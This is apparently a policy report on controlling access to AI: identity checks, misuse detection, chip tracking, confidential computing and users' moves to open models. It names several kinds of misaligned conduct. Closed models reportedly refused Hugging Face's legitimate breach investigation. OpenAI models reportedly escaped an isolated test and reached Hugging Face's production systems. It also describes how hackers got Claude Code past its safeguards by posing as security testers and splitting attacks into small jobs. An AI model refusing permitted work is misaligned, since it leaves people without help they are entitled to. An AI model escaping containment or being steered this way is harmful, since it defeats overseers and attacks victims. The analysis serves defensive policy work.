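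The US order of June 2026 applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. A rule based on location would have been easier to follow, as the sponsored post published by ISACA points out. A customer's internet address usually shows roughly where they are, but it doesn't show whether an engineer in Texas is a Brazilian or US citizen.

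Other controls depend on different facts about the user. A company that bans a hacker has to recognise the same person when they open a new account. Under the November rule on chips, a data centre must find out whether a customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. An app store may have to know whether a customer is an adult.

### What each check proves

| Method | What it shows | What it leaves open |
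|---|---|---|
| Payment details | Someone can pay with this card or account | Whether the payer is the user |
| Company verification | The company exists and the applicant can act for it | Which employees use the account and, without further checks, who owns the company |
| Identity document and selfie | The applicant looks like the person on an apparently genuine document | Who uses the account afterwards |
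| Age estimation | Roughly how old someone is, judging by their face or behaviour | Who they are |
| Credential for a single fact | A trusted issuer vouches for that fact | Whether the owner has lent someone their phone |

Even a document check might not have satisfied the June order. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists driver's licences as accepted ID, but an ordinary US licence does not show citizenship. A passport does, though roughly half of Americans don't have one.

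### Proving one fact without giving a name

Credentials for a single fact could avoid much of this disclosure. Suppose that Maria wants to use an AI service for adults, and her state's licensing office issues digital credentials. One common design works as follows:

1. The office lists facts about Maria, such as her name, her birth date and "over 18". It adds a different random number to each fact and runs each pair through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that nobody can practically reverse. It signs the list of fingerprints, along with a public key that matches a secret key on Maria's phone, and sends her everything.
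2. The AI company asks for proof that she is over 18 and sends her phone a new random number.
3. With Maria's approval, the phone sends the signed list, the fact "over 18" and the random number attached to that fact. It also signs the company's number with the secret key, which proves that the credential has not simply been copied.
4. The company calculates the fingerprint of "over 18", finds it on the list and checks both signatures.

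A century contains only about 36,500 possible birth dates, so without the random numbers the company could calculate the fingerprint of every date and see which one was on the list.

The office knows Maria's details but does not learn that she used the service, because the company can check the office's signature without contacting the office. The company learns that she is over 18 and which office vouched for her, but not her name or birth date. Maria sees what the company asked for and can refuse.

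However, the signed list is the same each time she uses it. Two companies could compare lists and discover that they share a customer, and the office could tell them her name. A zero-knowledge proof prevents this by letting the phone prove mathematically that it has a valid credential containing "over 18", without sending the list or the signature.

If users were completely anonymous, an AI company couldn't recognise a banned user who came back. To prevent this, the phone could combine a secret in the credential with the company's name to create a pseudonym. Maria would always have the same pseudonym at one company and a different one at every other. A company could then limit her to one account, or ban her permanently, without knowing who she is.

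By the end of 2026, EU countries have to offer residents digital wallets that can disclose a single fact about the holder. But Anthropic and OpenAI refuse digital IDs and ask for a physical one, so their users currently have to disclose much more.

### What AI companies ask for

Anthropic added age and identity checks to its terms for consumer accounts, effective 8 July 2026, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. ISACA's sponsored post dates the change to just after the June order, but PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* reports that Anthropic published the new terms on 8 June, four days before the order.

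Anthropic asks only some users to verify their identity, for example when they try to use certain features. These users photograph an identity document and may also have to take a live selfie. A contractor, Persona, holds the images, but Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, such as to review an appeal.

In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to be verified before using some of its advanced models. Under the current rules in its *API Organization Verification*, one person can verify only one account or organisation. Customers who fail verification keep their existing access.

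Both companies ask for more from people doing advanced security work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has offered three levels of access since October:

| | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
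| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also proof of expertise, such as an industry accreditation | Also authority to test such systems, and a review with the US government |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

All three levels include Mythos models, which only invited firms could use in early June. An independent researcher with a paid account can now apply, so identity checks have partly replaced the invitation list.

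OpenAI launched its equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individual applicants go through a government ID check and other checks, such as one on the security of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI accepts in its application form for businesses, *Request Daybreak Access*, that these measures will not prevent all misuse.

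### Chinese-owned customers

A company's registration does not always show who controls it. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred firms that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places Anthropic does not serve, such as China. The rule applies wherever the customer operates, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group can't sign up without breaking Anthropic's terms.

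Its competitors set different limits. In July 2026, OpenAI and Google confirmed to the *Financial Times* that they served Chinese groups through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore and Hong Kong, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. The groups included Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as having links to China's military. The sales were legal. OpenAI said it blocked access from inside China but allowed certain Chinese-owned companies to use its models elsewhere. Yubico, which sells security keys, says in its announcement *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* that OpenAI has since begun tightening access for "high-risk entities and jurisdictions".

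### Age checks in app stores

Utah passed the first US law requiring app stores to check customers' ages in March 2025, and Texas and Louisiana followed within months. Under the Texas law, a store must verify each account holder's age and put them in one of four groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. A parent must approve every app a minor downloads or buys. The store also tells developers which group a user is in, so the maker of a chatbot app would know that a user was a child without having to ask for a document. Under a less strict California law that applies from 2027, whoever sets up a device enters the user's age without having to prove it.

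In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld, six to three, a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages. But on 23 December a federal judge blocked another Texas law, which would have made app stores check users' ages, nine days before it was due to take effect. The judge compared it to making every bookshop check customers' ages at the door, because it covered almost all apps, most of which minors have a right to use. Texas appealed. The two rulings suggest that courts will accept an age check more readily if it covers a specific danger than if it covers everything in a store. Companies that choose to run checks themselves don't face this constitutional test.

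### How well identity checks work

Ordinary sign-up checks are weak, as the number of fake accounts shows. In June 2026, Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts to hold more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to the Taiwanese news report *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026). Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies more than seven months before those exchanges began. In September, it put the Alibaba campaign at 151 million exchanges and the total for five campaigns, including Alibaba's, at nearly 200 million, according to *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (Begeek, 2026).

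The June figures work out to about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day, which a busy programmer could easily match. If every account had needed a different person's ID and face, the operators would have had to recruit about 25,000 people or produce convincing forgeries. That would have been slower and more expensive, and would probably have left more evidence. It would still have been possible for a company as large as Alibaba, since some people will lend or sell their identities.

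Document checks also reject honest people. In a study published in 2024, the US General Services Administration tested five commercial products on 3,991 people. One of the better products wrongly rejected about 10.5% of users, give or take 4.5 percentage points. Another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others. Anthropic lets people try several times, so its final rejection rate may well be lower, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives an error rate in its verification guide.

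Age estimation is less precise. The National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six programs in 2024, and the most accurate had an average error of 3.1 years on visa photographs. A program like that can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. Services can set the threshold well above 18 and ask anyone who looks younger for a document, but then many young adults have to show one.

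Even a perfect identity check proves only who opened the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole API keys, the codes that let software use a model, from several organisations. They used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key's owner could have passed any identity check. The Gartner analyst Avivah Litan made the same point about OpenAI's organisation checks in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025), and recommended looking for abnormal behaviour on each account.

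AI companies have therefore started to protect verified accounts as well. Since 1 September 2026, individuals in OpenAI's programme have had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, which is much harder to steal than a password. Members of Anthropic's programme have to replace API keys at least every seven days. Under that rule, the thieves would have lost access within a week unless they could also steal the replacement key. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop allowing such keys even at the lowest level.

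### What people give up

The main objection to identity checks is that they end anonymity. People ask chatbots about their health, debts and legal problems, and a journalist or dissident may have good reason to fear a record that links those questions to a passport. Anthropic promises not to train models on verification data or share it for marketing, but it will hand over the data when the law requires it.

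In 2007, South Korea began requiring large websites to verify users' identities before they could post. In 2011, hackers stole data on about 35 million users of two popular online services. The Constitutional Court struck down the requirement in 2012. It found no clear fall in illegal posts, and noted that users had moved to foreign websites and that the system shut out foreigners without a Korean registration number.

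Storing identity documents also creates a target for thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that an attack on a contractor might have exposed the ID photographs of about 70,000 users. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that Anthropic's terms also cover templates of facial geometry, and people can't change their face the way they can change a stolen password. Persona holds the images, which keeps them off Anthropic's systems, but a contractor that serves many companies may be a more attractive target.

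The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have documents that a company's system can't handle. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer with a Taiwanese identity card described being locked out because the card was in Chinese and the account was in English. The developer also had a passport but could not try again. This is one person's report, but OpenAI's policy is that staff cannot manually override a verification result.

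The June order also covered foreign employees. An alert from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised Anthropic's customers to work out which foreign nationals could reach the models, even indirectly through a sales tool or an automated agent. Anthropic may see only the customer's API key in such cases, so the employer would have to sort its staff by nationality, which carries its own legal risk. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a US Justice Department claim that it had discriminated against non-citizen workers in its export checks.

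### Checking only for dangerous abilities

Narrow checks avoid most of these drawbacks. A student who wants help with an essay, or a programmer fixing known bugs, does not need Anthropic's security programme and can stay unverified. The people who do apply are mostly professionals whose employers and qualifications are already on record. Narrow checks also leave far fewer documents to steal, and someone who fails a check loses only the extra abilities.

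Identity checks still have drawbacks. Independent security researchers often work under pseudonyms, and Anthropic's programme requires their real names and usually the right to retain their data. Anthropic also considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over access, so it may refuse a genuine defender because of their country, even if their documents are good. That defender could still use Kimi K3 without showing any documents, but it is a weaker model.

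Narrow checks also do little against distillation, which needs only ordinary access. Extending document checks to every customer would make false accounts more expensive, but it would bring back the drawbacks that narrow checks avoid. Anthropic could instead ask for documents only when many accounts appear to be working together, but it would first have to detect that coordination from their usage.

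## Can usage records and monitored chips show what AI is being used for?

Usage records can show what a closed model's customers are doing with it, but providers sometimes recognise an attack only after it has begun. Monitored chips can report their location and what software they are running, which helps officials enforce limits on who may have chips. But the chips can't show whether someone is using a model to defend a network or break into it. Neither method covers a copied model on private hardware that reports nothing.

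### How providers find misuse

A company that hosts a model can search its customers' requests and the model's answers for as long as it keeps them. Classifiers check individual exchanges, while "probes" look for signs of harmful work in the model's internal calculations. Other software compares whole accounts, for example to find groups that send similar requests or share a payment card. Investigators then examine the most suspicious accounts and compare them with outside intelligence, such as internet addresses that known hackers have used.

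Investigators are necessary because misuse is so rare that even an accurate detector flags mostly innocent people. Suppose a service has ten million accounts, 100 of which belong to hackers. Its detector catches 99% of the hackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 hackers and about 10,000 harmless users.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains how Anthropic decides which hackers' accounts are most worrying. Anthropic scores each account from 0 to 100 by adding up the threat the user seems to pose, how much the model helped, and the actual or potential damage. Security teams traditionally multiply such factors, but multiplying would give a score of zero to an account that had produced working malware if investigators knew of no victim. Anthropic wants to catch such accounts before anyone is harmed.

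### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The best-documented case is a spying operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, a programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

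The hackers avoided detection at first by telling Claude that they worked for a security firm and were testing a client's defences. They also built software that divided each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the hackers did not give Claude the wider plan.

Investigators eventually noticed the attackers because the activity went on for so long. When they looked more closely, they found thousands of requests at peak times, with several operations a second, faster than any human could type. Claude was also taking in much more data than it wrote, which suggested it was sorting stolen files rather than explaining things to a reader. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a weakness and writing an attack, and a person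 spent two to ten minutes approving it.

Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying victims and the authorities. By then the group had broken into a handful of the targets. There was also evidence that the group had passed its access to other teams, and a ban from Claude would not have removed them from the victims' networks. Anthropic's records therefore helped it end the group's use of those accounts and warn victims, but did not prevent the first intrusions.

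### What later threat reports found

Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of that year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise. The sample also includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so it can't show how much misuse went unnoticed.

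The most dangerous users were hard to identify by how many hacking techniques they used. The typical account used 16. The group behind the 2025 spying campaign used 30 and got the maximum risk score of 100, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many, and several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it had set up Claude to carry an attack from one stage to the next. MITRE, a US nonprofit that keeps a standard catalogue of hacking methods, has added the campaign to its database. But Guru and colleagues point out that the catalogue has no entry for this kind of autonomy, so companies that use it to share warnings may leave out the most important sign of danger.

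Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which covers cases from the previous eight months, shows how little time a provider may have to respond. Criminals took about three hours to get from one stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems. Separately, Russian spies used AI agents to check whether security products detected their malware and to rebuild it until it went undetected. A ten-day investigation is too slow for attacks like these. On its most capable models, Anthropic now immediately blocks some kinds of request, such as attempts to steal data in bulk.

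Anthropic found no malicious use of its Fable or Mythos models in those eight months, apart from one distillation case. That suggests the safeguards on those models work, but Anthropic would have found the same thing if users had successfully hidden their misuse.

A provider's logs also cover only its own service. Anthropic can see how people use Claude, but the method behind the 2025 campaign doesn't depend on Claude. Free programs such as PentAGI now do much of the organising for an AI-run attack, and a hacker could use them with a private copy of Kimi K3. A more careful hacker could use Claude only for ordinary programming and give the suspicious jobs to the private copy.

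Customer records don't cover a developer's own experiments either. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had escaped a test it believed was isolated and reached Hugging Face's production systems. The models had been running with reduced safeguards.

### Measuring where a chip is

Anyone who runs a large model needs chips, even if no provider records the requests. Some governments and researchers therefore want the chips to report information, starting with their location.

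A location check can use the time a signal takes to go there and back. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip puts the chip at most 100 kilometres away:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose an exporter has a licence to send a chip to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. A trusted server in nearby Singapore sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. If the reply arrives within 1.5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 150 kilometres from the server. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

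A smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Johor to reply in place of the missing chip, but that computer wouldn't have the chip's secret key. It would have to forward the number to the chip in Shenzhen to be signed, which would add the 26 milliseconds the smuggler is trying to hide.

A slow reply proves much less. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen, or in Johor on a busy network. The server can repeat the test and use the fastest reply, but the test can only prove that a chip is near, not that it is far away.

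Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, location verification can place a chip to within about 20 miles at best. A signal travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even a small delay in the equipment matters. Accuracy of 20 miles is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but perhaps not Johor from Singapore.

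A chip in Johor would also pass the test if a Chinese company were renting it. The US rule of November 2026 depends on who gets the computing power, so a data centre would still have to identify its customers.

### Attestation, expiring licences and FlexHEG

Attestation is a way to check a chip's identity and what it is running. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and publishes a certificate for the matching public key. When someone requests proof, the chip calculates a fingerprint of its firmware, the basic software that controls it, and signs the fingerprint together with a fresh random number. The requester can then confirm that the chip is genuine and that its firmware is on an approved list.

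Expiring licences would let a government or manufacturer stop a chip from working. In 2024, researchers at RAND, a US think tank, described a scheme in which a chip would need a signed licence for a set number of operations and would slow down or stop when the licence ran out. The chip could count operations without an internet connection, so the owner could load each new licence by hand. A licence for 3 × 10^21 operations would last about three months on an H100 running constantly at 40% of its peak speed. A smuggled chip would work until its licence ran out, and its new owner would then have to ask for a renewal or bypass the licence check.

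The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Gomes cites work on it by Petrie and colleagues (2025). It would add a second, secure processor to each AI chip and seal both in a case that detects tampering. The secure processor would monitor the instructions and data passing through the chip and could block work that broke a rule. Rules might limit the size of a training run or require the owner to keep a signed log of each run. The system would be flexible because its rules could change after the chip was sold, for instance under a new treaty.

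| Method | What it can prove | What it cannot prove | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | The chip is within some distance of a known server | Who is using it | Yes, in Nvidia's tracking software |
| Attestation | The chip is genuine and runs approved firmware | Where it is, or why someone is using it | Yes, on Nvidia data-centre chips since the H100 |
| Expiring licence | Someone with the signing key approved further use | What the owner did with that approval | Not for AI chips, but Intel has used paid licences to unlock features on server chips |
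| FlexHEG | The chip followed rules about things it can measure | The user's intentions, or work on other chips | No, it is a research design |

FlexHEG is better suited to rules about training than rules about misuse, because the secure processor, like a cloud provider, would have trouble telling harmful work from ordinary work. A FlexHEG rule could instead require every model to run with an approved misuse filter. People could still run K3 without a filter on existing chips.

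### Nvidia's tracking software and the Chip Security Act

Location checks are starting to be used in practice. In December 2025 Nvidia announced location software that customers could choose to install. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its free tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

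The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the millions that Nvidia has sold. It uses both signal delay and server records to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

Congress may soon make tracking a legal requirement for exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require security features on them, starting with location verification, according to Legis1. A House committee approved the bill in March 2026, the week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super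 Micro Case* (2026).

That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Democratic congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays Foster's account and adds that the company never put this in writing. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes it hard to argue that rough location checks are infeasible. It is less clear how well they would work against smugglers who have studied them.

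The bill had not become law by 4 December, but its prospects had improved. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the banking committee, agreed on 3 December to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence act. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century.

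Even if the bill passes, it may not require chips to respond to location checks. Newsroom America describes three options in the draft: inspections of data centres, written statements from companies, or signals from the chips. Written statements would add little, because smugglers already falsify paperwork.

### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and whoever controls the machine could read it then. Confidential computing processes the data in a protected part of the processor that even the machine's owner cannot read, and encrypts anything that leaves it. The customer first asks for an attestation showing what software the machine is running, and sends the data only if it is the expected software.

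A monitored chip's attestation can include a fingerprint of the model and any filter running with it. A developer could use this to prove to a regulator that a data centre was running an approved version with its safeguards on, without handing over the weights. The developer could also place closed weights in a foreign data centre with less risk that the operator would copy them.

Confidential computing can also hide misuse. A hacker who rents a confidential machine can load K3 without letting the host see the model, the requests or the answers. The host would still have billing records and could see the amount of traffic. It could refuse to rent such machines unless customers proved by attestation that they were running an approved filter, but the hacker could then go to a host without that requirement.

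Speed is no longer much of a reason to avoid confidential computing. In 2024, researchers at Phala Network, a company that sells it, tested language models on Nvidia's H100 chips. Most typical requests took less than 7% longer with the protection on, and the slowdown was close to zero for the largest model, which had 70 billion parameters. The delay comes mainly from encrypting data as it moves between the main processor and the AI chip. Large models spend more of their time calculating inside the AI chip, so they slow down less. Nvidia says its newer Blackwell chips are almost as fast with the protection on as with it off.

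Kimi K3 is 40 times the size of the largest model in the Phala tests and has to run on many chips at once. Encrypting the traffic between those chips could slow it more.

### How similar is this to the Clipper chip?

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, cited Clipper, the NSA's failed telephone encryption chip, as a warning against putting back doors or kill switches in AI chips. His warning applies more to some of these proposals than to others.

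Two US agencies held the keys to Clipper, and police could use them to decrypt calls. A location check gives no such access, because the manufacturer only has to vouch for the chip's key, and the chip's signature reveals nothing about the customer's work. Expiring licences are closer to Clipper, because whoever held the signing key could shut down a foreign customer's data centre by refusing to renew its licence. FlexHEG's designers have suggested requiring several parties, possibly including rival governments, to approve any change to its rules.

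Buyers also have less freedom to refuse monitoring than they had with Clipper, which was voluntary for private use and which few people wanted. In Southeast Asia, Nvidia has reportedly made joining its monitoring programme a condition of official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The Chip Security Act would apply to every exporter of advanced chips, so foreign buyers could not avoid it by switching from Nvidia to AMD.

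The comparison is weakest on foreign substitutes. Customers in the 1990s could choose from hundreds of foreign encryption products, but only a few companies design leading AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of them. China's Huawei is the main alternative, but it has struggled to make enough chips even for China.

Distrust of US chips could still help Huawei. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, and officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Nvidia denied the allegation. Once buyers elsewhere have a good alternative, they may also avoid chips that the US government can track.

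A single design flaw could do as much damage to monitored chips as one did to Clipper, whose short checksum let users keep the encryption while preventing police from decrypting their messages. In October 2025, academics announced TEE.fail, an attack on the confidential computing features of Intel and AMD processors. With physical access to a server and equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted the keys that the processors used to prove a machine was protected. They could then forge that proof, even for a machine with Nvidia chips. They did not extract the Nvidia chips' own keys, so a location check that relied on those would still have worked.

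The owner of a data centre has easy physical access to its chips, and is often the person an inspector most needs to check. A flaw would also matter more if officials had come to rely on the system. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, argues that location checks would let the United States approve more chip exports. If smugglers then found a way round the checks, they could get hold of more chips than if officials had approved fewer exports. Manufacturers can often fix firmware with an update, but they can do little about a flaw in the chip itself after selling it.

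### Older chips

New requirements do not affect most chips already in use. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, lacks the H100's confidential computing features, and the owner of a newer chip can often leave the tracking software off. Gomes cites a US Justice Department case from December 2025 against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips with false shipping papers. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips, nearly seven times the threshold in the November rule on data centres.

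*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls for states to know reliably where advanced AI chips are, as they try to do with uranium. It describes adding location features through a firmware update as a manageable technical problem. It argues that enforcing export controls and verifying that old chips are out of use are harder, because these tasks never end and depend on people as well as technology.

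If tracking becomes standard, a chip that stops reporting will at least give inspectors a reason to visit. The chip may have been smuggled, but it may also be broken or in storage. The share of untracked chips should fall as data centres replace their equipment, though smuggled chips will probably stay in use longer because they are hard to replace. Even then, small models that run on laptops won't need a tracked chip.

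### The privacy objection

Critics of chip tracking worry that a system for finding smuggled chips could become a way to watch lawful customers. A government could ask first for a chip's location, then for how heavily it was being used, and eventually for the power to turn it off. Foreign companies may not want to give the US government this information or control, even if they are using the chips lawfully.

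The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that checking a chip's location by signal delay can protect privacy and need not enable government surveillance. This is convincing for the basic check, which needs only a signature and a time measurement. A private company could also run the check and tell officials only about chips that fail it.

The reply is less convincing for Nvidia's tool, which collects other records from the servers and, according to Faisal, can track chips for US government audits. But those records are useful because location alone can't show who is renting a chip. If Congress limits tracking to location, it will protect customers better, but officials will have to rely on data centres to tell them who the customers are.

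## What escapes all these controls, and what still works against it?

People can escape the controls on an AI service by switching to another supplier or by running a model on their own machine. The new supplier can usually still monitor them and cut them off, though it may be in another country. Nobody can monitor or cut off someone running a private copy on their own hardware. Defences against that person have to be built into the model before release or target the harm itself. Patching software faster and screening DNA orders help whichever model an attacker uses, but both have large gaps.

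### The move to Chinese models

The best public figures on switching come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one API. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week ending 22 November. Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese, and they processed 111 trillion tokens, 53% of the total. A year earlier, only one of the top nine was Chinese. American firms have switched too. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-July Chinese models were processing 58% of the tokens that US companies sent through OpenRouter.

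By 22 November, Chinese models had led American ones for 30 weeks in a row. Their lead began about six weeks before the US order of 12 June cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models, so the order did not start it. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* points to price. An OpenRouter employee said Chinese open models cost 60 to 90% less, and the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save millions.

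OpenRouter's customers are not typical. They can change models easily, so they probably care more than most about price. OpenRouter's figures also leave out developers' own APIs, the big cloud platforms, consumer apps and private machines. Counting tokens gives cheap bulk work the same weight as difficult work. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) reports a different ranking by spending. In writing software, the largest category, Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of spending and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, took 10%.

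These customers have left American developers but have not escaped supervision, because OpenRouter is an American company and whoever hosts the model still receives every request.

### Reactions to the June order

Some suppliers used the order to advertise. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and Japan's Sakana advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was a coincidence. The publicity may have been a response to the order, but a model like GLM-5.2 takes more than a day to train, so the developers must have decided to build their models before the order.

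Governments also took the order as a warning. Within three days, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day* (2026) called it a significant step towards normalising such cut-offs. In November, India's government was considering asking its defence and aerospace sectors to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign companies' most advanced ones, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models in critical sectors* (2026).

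Most European companies stayed with American suppliers. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* found that they still choose mainly on performance and value for money. Some spread the risk, as Siemens does by using DeepSeek and Qwen alongside American and European models. Allied governments seemed to want their access back more than they wanted to leave American suppliers. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) notes that G7 leaders reportedly discussed restoring it through a "trusted partners" channel.

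### The investigation that closed models refused

Besides price and politics, refusals by closed models can lead users to choose open ones. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 in July 2026 because closed models would not help it investigate a break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its investigators had to submit a log of more than 17,000 events, including real attack commands and malicious code, and that the providers' safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) says the models that refused were Claude Opus and Fable.

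The company needed an open model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the break-in. With it, the investigators finished in hours what would usually take days, and none of the stolen passwords and keys in the log left the company's systems. Closed OpenAI models with reduced safeguards had carried out the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that they included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

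Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. Verified access is another solution. Since October, Anthropic has offered looser safeguards to approved defenders. It aims to decide on applications within two days, so a company would need to apply before an attack.

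### Cutting off and watching

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described a more general version of this problem in 2019. Global networks for money and data tend to run through a few hubs. In Woodward and Rogoyski's summary, a state with power over a hub can cut opponents off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, and watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, the US Treasury obtained data from SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use for international payments. In 2012, SWIFT cut off Iranian banks to comply with European sanctions.

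The United States has both powers over closed AI models. It cut off Anthropic's foreign customers in June, and it can make American companies hand over data they hold abroad. But both powers depend on customers staying with American companies. Woodward and Rogoyski say the theory predicts that "coercion invites exit, and repeated coercion accelerates it". A government that cuts people off to prevent misuse may therefore also lose access to data about the people it was worried about.

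Satellite navigation is a useful test of that prediction. Until May 2000, the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, which could put a receiver off by about 100 metres. Chavez notes that in 2007 the United States committed to building future satellites without this feature. Europe built its own system, Galileo, anyway. EU governments approved its development in 2002, and its first services began in December 2016. Woodward and Rogoyski explain this by saying that other countries never fully believe such promises.

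GPS only partly supports the prediction. Europe took more than 16 years to get a working alternative, Galileo, and people didn't stop using GPS. Most new phones combine signals from both systems, so Galileo is more a backup than a replacement. Europe also wanted the industry and jobs, and Russia's system began as a Soviet military project. GPS can't be used to test the panopticon effect, because receivers pick up signals without sending any back, so the satellites can't detect who is using them.

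AI customers can leave much faster because they can already download good alternatives, but building their own is harder. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced AI, and that training a single leading model may cost more than $1 billion by 2027. About 70% of the national AI projects in one index have a foreign partner, usually an American one. For most countries, leaving American models therefore means relying on Chinese ones.

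### If China stops publishing

China may restrict its own releases. Sharma (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that the government is considering export controls on the weights of its companies' most advanced models. It could build on existing rules. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that developers must already pass a security assessment and register a model before offering it to the Chinese public. Compliance Week argues that a few additions would extend China's 2023 rules to the release of weights.

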